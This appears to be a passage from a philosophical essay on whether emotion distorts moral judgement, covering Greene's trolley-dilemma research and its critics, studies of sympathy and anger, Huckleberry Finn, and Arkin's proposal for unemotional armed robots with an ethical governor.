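4. A verdict that depends on something that makes no moral difference deserves little trust.
5. So the refusal to push deserves little trust.

Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, with hands, sticks or stones, so we evolved strong reactions to that kind of violence but not to pulling levers. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

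This is a modern version of the weak form of the claim that emotion distorts moral judgement. On this view, the emotion misleads because it responds to an irrelevant feature of the act. Disgust at a smelly courtroom, by contrast, has nothing to do with the act, so the failure of the disgust experiments doesn't count against this view.

Greene also uses the argument against Kantian ethics. He suggests that deontological philosophers feel that certain acts are wrong and then devise principles about rights and duties to justify the feeling, much as Haidt's participants invented reasons for condemning what disgusted them. If so, Kant believed he was following reason but was in fact rationalising his emotions.

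Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, finds little or no evidence that explicit deontological theories are rationalisations of this sort. His most difficult example for Greene is Kant's claim that one must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that one should lie, so Kant can hardly have been rationalising a common reaction. Greene seems to treat this as a rare case of a philosopher following an explicit theory to an unwelcome conclusion, but Kant said he generally reached his conclusions by following his theory.

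### Berker's objection

Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), objects that the argument rests entirely on its second premise, that closeness is morally irrelevant, and that brain scans do not support this premise. Suppose scans had shown that people refuse to push because of a calm, unemotional calculation about how far away the victim is. If distance is morally irrelevant, their refusal would be just as untrustworthy. Now suppose that an emotion made people refuse, but that it responded to something morally important. The fact that it was an emotion would then be no reason to distrust it. Greene and Singer can only use moral reflection to decide whether closeness is morally relevant, and that is the method critics of intuition wanted science to replace.

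In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene accepts that science can't produce moral conclusions without a moral premise, but argues that it can show what our verdicts depend on, which we often don't know. Few people who refuse to push would give physical contact as their reason, and many would be embarrassed to learn that it influenced them. This is a good defence of experiments in ethics, but the experiments it defends are mostly questionnaires that change one detail of a story at a time, and they would be just as informative without any brain scans.

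Greene's second argument depends more on psychology. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions, he argues, are reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them by trial and error. For unfamiliar problems, such as those that new technology creates, we should deliberate instead. Because this argument relies on whether a verdict is automatic, Berker's objection has less force against it. But the argument favours utilitarian verdicts only if people typically reach them by deliberation.

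The first premise has also become harder to defend. Greene's later work, as Kahane reports, suggests that people respond to the combination of an intention to harm and "personal force", the use of one's own muscles on the victim. In the footbridge dilemma, you use the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the workman on the siding dies only as a side effect. Many philosophers think this difference matters a great deal. If people react to pushing partly because of the intention, they aren't reacting only to something morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer could say that intention is irrelevant too, but a Kantian would disagree.

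Even if closeness is the only difference between the two dilemmas and is morally irrelevant, it follows only that they deserve the same answer. That answer could be to push the man and pull the lever, or to do neither. Thomson later came to think that a bystander may not divert the trolley.

A utilitarian also can't reject a verdict simply because it began with a feeling. Someone who didn't care about the five workmen would have no reason to count them, and according to Kahane, Greene himself speculates that utilitarian judgements originate in emotional responses to harm.

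### Utilitarian or merely counterintuitive?

Kahane's main objection is that researchers have confused the contrast between utilitarian and non-utilitarian judgements with the contrast between counterintuitive and intuitive ones. Approving of pushing the man is both utilitarian and counterintuitive, in that it goes against most people's immediate response. Any extra time, effort or brain activity might therefore come from resisting that response rather than from the verdict being utilitarian.

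To separate whether a judgement is utilitarian from whether it is intuitive, Kahane and his colleagues also used dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as whether to tell a lie that would prevent serious harm. They asked one group of people for their unreflective verdicts to find out which answer was intuitive in each dilemma, then scanned the brains of another group as they made their judgements. Patterns of brain activity were similar for utilitarian and deontological judgements when both were intuitive, and also when both were counterintuitive.

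Greene could answer that people who refuse to tell a helpful lie have an unusually strong aversion to lying, so their refusal is emotional even though most people find it strange. This may be true of some, but his argument would be circular without evidence of the aversion other than the refusal itself.

Kahane also thinks that in the footbridge dilemma, people who approve of pushing use the slow process to weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill, and decide that the first is stronger here. They can hardly be using it just to work out that five is more than one, since people who refuse to push can count as well. Most of those who approve say that pushing is permissible, whereas a strict utilitarian would say it is required. Kahane cites other studies in which people who made utilitarian judgements tended to feel guilty, which makes more sense if they thought they had overridden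 a real duty than if they had dismissed their reluctance as a mere reflex. Philosophers since Kant have recognised this sort of weighing, and it is incompatible with utilitarianism, which has only one duty.

This account fits the verdicts better than Greene's, but it still allows emotion a role. How much weight a person gives the duty not to kill might depend on how she feels about pushing someone. Kahane sets that question aside. Like May, he thinks quick judgements need not be emotional.

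### How much people feel when they judge

If emotion makes people reject pushing, those who feel more emotion should reject pushing more firmly. Horne and Powell (2016) tested this in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* by asking people to rate their emotions before and after reading a dilemma, and then to rate on a six-point scale how appropriate the harmful act would be.

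In the first experiment, 261 people each read one of Greene's 44 original dilemmas. People reacted more emotionally to the personal dilemmas and approved less of the actions proposed in them, as Greene's theory predicts. But the personal dilemmas were also more gruesome. They involved cutting off a man's head or performing painful experiments on children, whereas one of the impersonal dilemmas was about whether to vote for an environmental policy that would harm people.

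Horne and Powell therefore used pairs of stories that differed as little as possible. In one pair, a fire will break out on a space station unless a module is emptied of oxygen, but an astronaut leaving the module would block the doorway and stop the safety system from working. In the personal version you push him back into the module, and in the impersonal version you press a switch that seals the doorway before he reaches it. In both versions he dies and the others survive. The two kinds of story aroused almost equally strong emotions in the 616 people tested, but they still approved less of the personal acts, giving them an average rating of 2.98, compared with 3.75 for the impersonal ones.

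People who became angrier or more disgusted approved slightly less, with a correlation of −0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. Changes in guilt had no detectable connection with the verdicts. Greater anger and disgust explained roughly 4 per cent of the difference between personal and impersonal acts, so something else must explain most of it.

Greene's defenders can reply that people may not notice a brief emotional reaction, or may discount it once a questionnaire has drawn their attention to it. Horne and Powell accept both possibilities. The study that Heinzelmann and colleagues cite, in which people who sweated more approved of less harm, supports this reply because measuring sweat doesn't depend on self-report. But the questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect large emotional changes after people read any of the dilemmas.

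Attempts to change people's emotions have given conflicting results. In 2006 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people were more willing to approve of pushing the man just after watching a comedy clip, perhaps because amusement had offset their negative reaction. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found the opposite with the crying baby. After rating pleasant material, 9 of 45 people approved of smothering it, compared with 18 of 45 in a control group.

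There is better evidence that a lack of feeling for others makes people more willing to approve of the sacrifice. *Cold or calculating?*, a 2013 brain-scan study, found that people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to give counterintuitive utilitarian answers, and so did people with antisocial tendencies and little concern for others. Only the antisocial trait was associated with lower activity in a brain area linked to empathy and guilt. This supports Greene's idea that an emotional aversion normally holds people back from approving of harm. It also makes a utilitarian answer weaker evidence of careful reasoning, since some people may give that answer because they care little about the victim.

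### Whether utilitarian answers are slower

The other half of Greene's theory, that utilitarian answers take deliberation, has held up less well. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times from the 2001 study and found that approval appeared slower only when the analysis included a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5 per cent of participants approved of the act. Greene accepted much of this criticism but replied that the dual-process theory does not depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. He pointed to later evidence, including the experiment with the stream of digits.

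Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had participants respond to a dilemma as fast as they could and then answer again after thinking it over. If Greene is right, many people should reject the sacrifice at first and then approve it. Quinlan and Cohen report that this happened in only about 11 per cent of cases, while in about 74 per cent people approved both times. Nearly nine out of ten final utilitarian answers had therefore been utilitarian from the start.

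Some experiments do support Greene. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found that people who had to remember a complicated pattern of dots were less likely to approve of killing one person to save five, but no less likely to approve of killing one to save 500. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani, 2014) lists several other supporting results, including that people with a better working memory tend to give more utilitarian answers and that lack of sleep slows those answers down.

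The larger studies give less support to Greene's theory. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested over 1,400 people. Those who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who had to wait. This difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the one Greene's theory predicts. A distracting task made no significant difference either.

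Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of 14,003 participants in which researchers distracted people, tired them out, hurried them, or encouraged them to think. The average effect on verdicts was 0.06, on much the same scale as the *d* used for the disgust experiments. It was in the direction Greene predicts but not statistically significant, and it fell to −0.02 after a correction for unpublished studies. The average was 0.05 for difficult personal dilemmas, which defenders of the theory often say are the only fair test.

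Studies that had checked that their methods changed how people were thinking did show a small but significant effect of 0.11, before any correction for missing studies. Rehren's analysis covers which verdicts people reach, not how long they take, so it leaves open whether distraction slows utilitarian answers, as Greene and colleagues found in 2008. But if deliberation produced most of these answers, interfering with it should make them noticeably rarer.

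### What remains of the theory

The difference between pushing and pulling is real and widespread. In 2022 Bago and many colleagues repeated one of Greene's later experiments in 45 countries and found that people in every group of cultures disapproved more of harm that involved personal force. In Western countries this effect depends on the intention to harm, but it was less clear whether it does elsewhere. A reaction found in so many cultures could have evolved, as Singer suggests, but it could also be learned, since every society has reasons to teach its children not to push people.

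Quinlan and Cohen go further than most critics and argue that nothing could falsify the dual-process theory. They say researchers label an answer "utilitarian", assume that utilitarian reasoning produced it, and then cite the answer as evidence of that reasoning. When a prediction fails, researchers can say that the dilemma didn't arouse enough emotion. This criticism is fair for some later revisions of the theory but too strong for Greene's original version. He predicted that utilitarian answers would be slower and that distraction would make them rarer, and most of the evidence is now against both predictions.

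Cohen and colleagues propose a single process instead, in which people compare how much they value the lives on each side and decide slowly when the two values are close. They report that a mathematical model of this process accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation in people's choices and response times. The model treats the reluctance to push as a bias towards doing nothing, but it doesn't explain why pushing would produce a stronger bias than pulling a lever. An emotional aversion to violence is an obvious possible explanation.

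The best-supported part of Greene's theory is therefore the claim that an aversion to harming people influences verdicts in these dilemmas. Evidence from people with little concern for others and from patients with frontal damage supports it, though Horne and Powell's results suggest that the feelings people can report explain little. The claim that utilitarian answers come from slow calculation has much weaker support, because many people seem to approve of the sacrifice as automatically as others reject it. This also weakens Greene's camera argument. His and Singer's original argument doesn't depend on slow calculation, but it assumes that closeness is morally irrelevant and that it is the main reason people refuse to push. The evidence about intention casts doubt on the second assumption.

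## How sympathy and anger bias moral judgement, and how they correct it

Greene and Singer distrust the reluctance to push because they think it responds to something irrelevant. Critics of sympathy make a similar complaint, but sympathy is harder to dismiss because, unlike disgust at a bad smell, sympathy for a sick child concerns someone whose interests are at stake. It can still lead to an unfair decision if nobody has described other sick children who have an equal claim.

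### Moving one child up a waiting list

Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, had students listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for a drug that would make her remaining time more comfortable. The researchers had invented Sheri and the charity. They asked half the students to imagine how she felt and the other half to listen objectively. Each student could then move her into a group that would get help at once, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Of the students who had imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of the objective listeners.

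In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson defines empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. It need not match what the other person feels, since one can feel tender towards a frightened child without being frightened. *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, a discussion paper about health care, suggests that such concern causes unfairness because people focus on one person and forget the others. A nurse who lingers with one patient may neglect the rest without ever deciding that they matter less.

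The experiment is weaker evidence about moral judgement than it may seem. In a companion experiment, students who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral. Sympathy changed what they did without changing how they judged it. On Bobonich's reading, Leontius's judgement likewise stayed sound.

Sympathy may sometimes change the verdict too. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* describes a very small experiment, in which 27 people rated the fairness of a 90–10 split of money. Their average rating was 1.15 when they felt little concern for the person responsible and 2.16, still low, when the researchers had aroused their concern for that person.

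It also matters who loses out when someone acts on sympathy. In *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, Wang (2025) studied 111 Chinese children aged ten to twelve. Those who felt empathic concern for the other player were more willing to accept a split that left them with less and to refuse one that gave them more. These children were generous with their own share, whereas Batson's students gave away other children's places in the queue.

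No one seems to have directly replicated the waiting-list experiment. Researchers have repeated a related experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, this time with 280 undergraduates. Asking people to imagine someone's feelings did not significantly increase helping, although those who felt more empathy helped more. The gap between 33 and 73 per cent may therefore be larger than the true effect.

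### One named child and millions of unnamed ones

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars for completing a survey and invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old in Mali facing severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. On average, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

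Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made people consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Small and colleagues think the bias lies in caring so differently about similar people. They don't claim that anyone had been giving Rokia too much, since there is no correct amount.

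The researchers think Rokia's story arouses sympathy, and that deliberation can weaken this sympathy but can't create it for victims who never aroused it. In a later study, people gave Rokia less if they had just done arithmetic than if they had just written down what they felt on reading words such as "baby". Neither task changed how much people gave to victims described by statistics. But in the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read statistics, so the evidence that sympathy caused the difference in giving is indirect.

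Other studies give little support for this difference. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, in which Maier and colleagues found no effect. Across 41 results from other experiments, the average correlation between identifying a victim and giving more was only 0.05. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review by René Bekkers and colleagues reached the same negative conclusion from field experiments and a preregistered study. Rokia's photograph may have raised more money on that campus in the early 2000s, but the evidence does not support treating the effect as a general fact about sympathy.

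### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom relied on both lines of research in *Against Empathy* (2016). He defines empathy as feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark, and people tend to point it at those who are nearby, attractive or like themselves. If a vaccine makes one little girl very ill, for example, people who feel her suffering may want to end the vaccination programme, even if more children would die without it. Nobody can feel for those children, because nobody knows yet who they would be. Bloom adds that empathy with victims can make people cruel, as when stories of atrocities build support for a war. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people without sharing their feelings, and working out how best to help them.

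Batson's experiment fits this argument badly. Batson tried to arouse sympathy, compassion and tenderness, which are much closer to what Bloom recommends than to what he attacks. Yet 73 per cent of the compassionate students moved Sheri up the queue, which suggests that compassion, like empathy, can focus concern on one person at the expense of others. Bloom can reply that reasoning has to direct compassion, but his opponents say the same about empathy, which they treat as a capacity that people need to cultivate, like courage.

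People can also direct their empathy towards those they would usually overlook. Batson and others later found that imagining the feelings of one member of a stigmatised group, such as a woman with AIDS, improved people's attitudes to the whole group. The donation experiments are shaky evidence for another common reply, that people who suppress empathy just care less, as Rokia's donors seemed to after their lesson. Bloom's best argument is still his vaccine example, which doesn't depend on those experiments. When a decision affects many people and only some of them can be identified, empathy for those people is a poor way to judge the total harm.

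### Anger that outlasts its object

Anger about one event can carry over into later judgements of unrelated ones. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, showed people either an infuriating video or a neutral one. In what seemed to be a separate study, the participants then decided on responsibility and punishment in fictional injury cases. Angry people took fewer details into account, and the angrier they were, the more they punished. *On Being Angry and Punitive* describes a possible mechanism in which angry people see a wrongdoer as having had more control over what happened and then use this to justify blame.

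Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and reason*, asked what might stop the anger from spreading. They showed 106 students a film scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. They told some students that the man had been properly punished, told others that he had got off on a technicality, and told the rest nothing. Another 27 students saw no film. Everyone then judged four careless or dishonest people. One was a parking attendant who leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill. The car rolls into a scooter and breaks the rider's bones.

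The three groups who saw the film were equally angry. Among students who thought the attacker had escaped punishment, anger accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in how harshly they judged the other four people, compared with at most 3 per cent in the other groups. Students who thought justice had been done punished people more if they believed those people had intended harm, as the law generally does. Among those who thought the attacker had escaped punishment, intention no longer made a significant difference once the researchers took anger into account.

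The result needs some caution because it depends on a group of only 29 students. The researchers also varied the news about the attacker, not the amount of anger within each group, so the angriest students may have been those who cared most about punishing wrongdoers. Or the students may have reasoned that courts are too lenient and that someone should make up for it. Goldberg and colleagues reject this explanation because no student reported seeing a connection between the film and the four cases, but that is weak evidence if people often reason without noticing, as May argues.

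If the finding is right, anger distorts judgement less blindly than critics such as Seneca feared, because it stops affecting other cases once the case that provoked it is settled. The Jury Expert (2011), a magazine for trial consultants, similarly reports that anger, more than disgust, depends on whether someone caused harm, who was to blame and whether justice followed. New facts can therefore calm an angry person. Anger also makes people act against their own self-interest. In economic experiments described by Kauppinen, people pay to have money taken from a player who has kept nearly all of a windfall and left a stranger with little or nothing.

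### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

In these experiments, sympathy or anger leads people away from a sound principle. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considered a case in which sympathy leads someone away from a bad one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from a slave-owning town, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows has taught him that helping a slave escape is theft. As they near free territory, his conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck lies to protect Jim and says the man is white.

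Huck doesn't conclude that slavery is wrong. He thinks he has behaved badly and blames weakness and a poor upbringing. Bennett argues that all the reasons Huck can state favour turning Jim in, and only his sympathy opposes it. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then says "All right, then, I'll go to hell" and tears it up.

Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In a 1943 speech, Himmler told his officers that most of them knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, and praised them for having endured this and remained decent. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some sympathy for the people he was murdering and overrode it for the sake of his principles. Bennett considers the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards even worse in one respect, because Edwards approved of eternal torment in hell, apparently without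 feeling any pity.

Bennett advises testing principles and sympathies against each other, since one's principles may be as bad as Huck's. He doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win. A parent, for example, sometimes has to hold down a screaming child for an injection.

Neither example shows that sympathy is a reliable guide to what is right. Huck also feels sorry for Miss Watson, Jim's owner, and asks himself what the poor old woman ever did to him to deserve such mean treatment. Hannah Arendt observed that Himmler taught killers to turn their pity on themselves, so that they thought of the horrible things they had to watch instead of what they did to people. Readers can tell which of these sympathies to trust only because they already know that slavery and mass murder are wrong. But Bennett needs only the weaker claim that sympathy can give someone with terrible principles a reason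 to stop when argument from those principles could not.

### Whether Huck judges rightly

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than he gives himself. As he and Jim talk, joke and look after each other on the raft, Huck gradually comes to see Jim as a person like himself. He never puts this into words, but it makes him reluctant to betray Jim, and Jim's humanity is also what makes betraying him wrong. In Arpaly's view, a person's action has moral worth if he does it for the reasons that make it right, even if he mistakenly believes it is wrong.

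A Kantian will object that Huck did the right thing by luck, since sympathy can also move an onlooker to help a thief carry his loot. If Huck is only fond of Jim, he would have protected him just as readily if Jim were a murderer. Arpaly can answer that Huck responds to Jim's humanity, not merely to his company. The novel leaves this uncertain. Huck later invents a steamboat accident, and when Tom Sawyer's aunt asks if anyone was hurt, he says no, then adds that it killed a black man. He may just be saying what she expects, but nothing in the scene suggests that he applies what he learned about Jim to anyone else.

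Even if Arpaly is right, Huck acts rightly but judges that he has done wrong. His later behaviour counts against crediting him with a second, unconscious judgement that Jim deserves protection. When Tom Sawyer offers to help free Jim, Huck is shocked and thinks less of Tom. To correct his moral judgement, Huck would have had to treat his reluctance as evidence against what his town had taught him, and this never occurs to him.

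### Emotion as perception of value

Some philosophers think reluctance like Huck's is evidence. They hold that emotions resemble perceptions, in that anger presents someone as having done wrong much as sight presents a tomato as red. Kauppinen's example is the boxing match in Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*. Someone with no sense of humour could learn from a book that the scene is funny, but someone who watches it and laughs has more direct access to what is funny about it.

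On this view, emotion can direct attention before any reasoning starts. Suppose a manager feels uneasy while her team laughs at a new colleague's accent. She hasn't yet formed an opinion, but her unease keeps her attention on his face, and she notices that he has stopped speaking. A person who felt nothing might reason well about the incident if asked, but might never notice anything to reason about.

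The main objection to comparing emotion with perception is that we ask people to justify their emotions but not their perceptions. We ask a man why he is furious with his neighbour, and criticise him if he has no good answer, but nobody needs a reason for seeing a tomato as red. Bennett Helm raises this objection. If anger itself needs reasons, it can't be the starting point that supports other moral beliefs. Michael Brady concludes that emotions are only useful stand-ins, which direct attention to the features that justify a verdict. On his view, the manager's unease is a good reason to look at her colleague again, but it doesn't prove that the laughter was cruel.

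Evolution gives another reason to doubt moral feelings. Richard Joyce imagines a woman who learns that a pill made her believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and would have done so whatever had happened there. She would no longer be justified in believing it. Joyce thinks natural selection is like this pill, because it gave people moral feelings that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not the resulting beliefs were true. David Enoch replies that survival is at least somewhat good, so feelings that promote it will often produce roughly correct judgements, which reasoning can start from. This reply works well for a parent's love but badly for hostility towards neighbouring tribes.

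Defenders of emotion can say that we check one perception against others and can check emotions the same way. A man can ask whether he is still angry after hearing his neighbour's side, or whether he would be angry if his brother had done the same thing, which is close to Hume's way of correcting sympathy. But such checks have limits, since nobody in Huck's town would have told him that his conscience was wrong. Brady's modest version therefore seems the most defensible. It explains how an emotion can improve someone's judgement without treating the emotion as an authority.

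### Reasoning towards the answer one wants

Reasoning can fail to correct the bias emotions cause, because people often reason towards a conclusion they already favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Loewenstein and Small argue that people look for reasons to help those they sympathise with, and for excuses not to help when they feel no sympathy. Someone who is unmoved by a beggar may remember having read that money given to beggars is spent on drink. That may be a good argument against giving, but he would not have looked for it if the beggar had been his cousin.

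In 2009 Eric Luis Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues found a similar pattern with a version of the footbridge dilemma. Some participants considered killing Tyrone Payton to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic, and others considered killing Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest a black man and a rich white one. Liberal participants were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone. Both choices traded one life for 100, so these participants seem to have relied more on the numbers when they liked the conclusion.

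Not all the evidence for self-serving moral judgement is sound. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2007) reported that people judged an unfair act more leniently when they or members of their own group had done it, but FORRT lists a failed 2024 replication.

Reasoning sometimes corrects a first reaction. Small and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Linda Skitka and others in which people decided how much help with drug costs to give patients with AIDS. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients who seemed responsible for their infection. Without the distraction, liberals gave these patients as much as the others, while conservatives still gave them less. Time to think allowed people to act on principles they already held, which differed between the two groups.

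### When emotion helps and when it harms

The clearest evidence that emotion harms judgement comes from cases where several people have claims and the person deciding feels for only one of them. Kauppinen suggests that emotions may be better guides to goodness than to justice, because justice often requires balancing competing claims. Sympathy for Sheri could help a student understand how much the drug would mean to her, but not how much it would mean to the child at the top of the list. One remedy is to learn about that child too before deciding.

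Compassion can also bring kindness into conflict with honesty, even when nobody is treated unfairly. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) asked people to give feedback on a badly written essay, and found that those who felt compassion for the writer were more likely to lie to spare the writer's feelings. It isn't obvious that their judgement got worse, because while they may have given kindness too much weight, a stricter marker may have given it too little.

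Anger does the most harm when it comes from an unrelated, unresolved wrong. Lerner and colleagues found that it had less influence on punishment when people knew they would have to justify their decisions. They were just as free to be angry, but they considered more of the details. Accountability doesn't always have this effect. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports that people who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them, and that people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. People think most self-critically when they don't know the audience's views and haven't yet taken a position. A judge who must publish her reasons is therefore better protected against leftover anger if she starts writing them before she has made up her mind, and if her readers aren't demanding a conviction.

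Researchers can show that sympathy made a decision unfair by comparing how people with equal claims were treated, but to show that it made a verdict more accurate, they would need to know the right verdict in advance. Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim is a persuasive example partly because almost nobody now doubts that slavery was wrong. His case suggests that emotion is most useful when it comes from close acquaintance with someone whose interests a person's principles ignore.

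Legal views of anger are mixed for similar reasons. Maroney (2012) quotes Judge Richard Posner's warning to beware of the angry judge, but argues that the law also values what anger contributes. She prefers Aristotle's approach of asking whether the anger is right for the occasion. By that test, the anger of the judge in the builder's case is right if the builder really did offer the bribe and she would be equally angry with a builder she liked. If her anger is left over from the morning's case, in which a worse offender went free on a technicality, she should wait before sentencing the builder.

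## Whether weapons without fear or anger would judge better

An angry judge can put off sentencing, but a soldier whose friend has just died in an ambush may have only seconds to decide whether the man running towards him is an attacker. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots could eventually respect the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, partly because engineers can build them without emotions that "cloud their judgment".

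### The argument for unemotional weapons

Arkin relies on three premises:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, partly out of fear, anger, frustration or a wish for revenge.
2. Engineers can build robots that lack these emotions.
3. Such robots will eventually be able to identify legitimate targets and apply the laws of war at least as well as people can.

He concludes that using such robots would save civilian lives. He doesn't expect them to be perfect, only better than soldiers. The third premise is a prediction. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner admitted in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2016) that the technology still couldn't identify targets accurately in most situations.

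Arkin's case against fear is stronger than it first looks, but it has less to do with emotion than it seems to. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot to save himself. A robot can hold fire and move closer, because its commander can accept losing it. Even a perfectly calm soldier would lack this advantage, since he still has a life to protect.

Arkin also says that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This is a clearer case of clouded judgement, because stress leads people to believe something false. His remaining reasons have little to do with emotion. Robots could have better sensors, combine information faster, and report abuses by the soldiers working alongside them.

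Many war crimes also have causes that could affect a calm person. Arkin's own list includes unclear orders, poor training, pressure to produce a high body count, and the prospect of profit or military advantage from killing civilians. An army that kills civilians for gain could program its robots to do the same.

Arkin's group designed an "ethical governor" to make robots follow the law. This program checks each proposed attack before the robot can fire. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, if the robot's orders don't require it, or if the expected civilian harm is disproportionate. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it may attack. Its control software selects an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural site.

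### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Arkin gives separate figures for some of the other answers:

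| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly destroying property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

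*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat worse figures for the soldiers. According to the paper, 13 per cent had needlessly damaged property, and only 44 per cent would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

The survey probably doesn't represent the whole force, since Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* that officials had chosen the units with the most combat. On the other hand, some soldiers may have kept quiet about what they had done, even in an anonymous survey. There were also no earlier results for comparison, because the survey team had to write its ethics questions from scratch, according to *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*.

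Arkin also needs evidence that emotion causes the misconduct. Very angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat non-combatants, but so were soldiers who had seen heavy combat and those with signs of mental illness. These are often the same people, and Warner and colleagues note that the 2006 report included no systematic analysis to separate the causes.

Warner and colleagues attempted such an analysis with 421 soldiers from one brigade. When they considered several factors together, only exposure to combat significantly predicted mistreatment of non-combatants. But only 28 of the soldiers admitted any mistreatment, and Warner and colleagues did not measure anger, which may be one way combat leads to it.

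*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) provides better support for Arkin. Aggression was more strongly associated with unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.30) than witnessing atrocities (0.14), fighting (0.13) or post-traumatic stress disorder (0.04) were. But aggression isn't the same as anger, and some association was to be expected because unethical conduct such as kicking a civilian is itself aggressive.

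Even a firm link between anger and misconduct would be evidence about what soldiers did, not about what they thought was right. A soldier who kicks a prisoner in a rage may know that it is wrong, as Leontius may have known that he should not look at the corpses. This hardly affects Arkin's practical case, because the prisoner gets hurt whether or not the soldier knows it is wrong. The laboratory experiments on leftover anger are better evidence that anger distorts judgement.

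Armies can also reduce misconduct by training soldiers instead of replacing them. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in which soldiers and their leaders discussed film scenes about ethical problems. Before this training, 13.6 per cent of one sample said they had needlessly damaged property, compared with 5.0 per cent of a second sample afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained control group, so something else may have caused these changes. Still, the results suggest that Arkin should compare his robots with well-trained soldiers rather than with the soldiers of 2006.

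### A number in place of guilt

Arkin does not want to do without emotion altogether. He and Patrick Ulam designed an "ethical adaptor", which gives the robot a number standing for guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. The number rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, or when its operators criticise it. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons.

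In simplified form, the rule for each attack is:

guilt added = *a* × (weighted harm + criticism − threshold)

The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allows have a weight of 50 per unit of excess, and excessive damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The death of a friendly soldier has infinite weight, so one such death disables every weapon.

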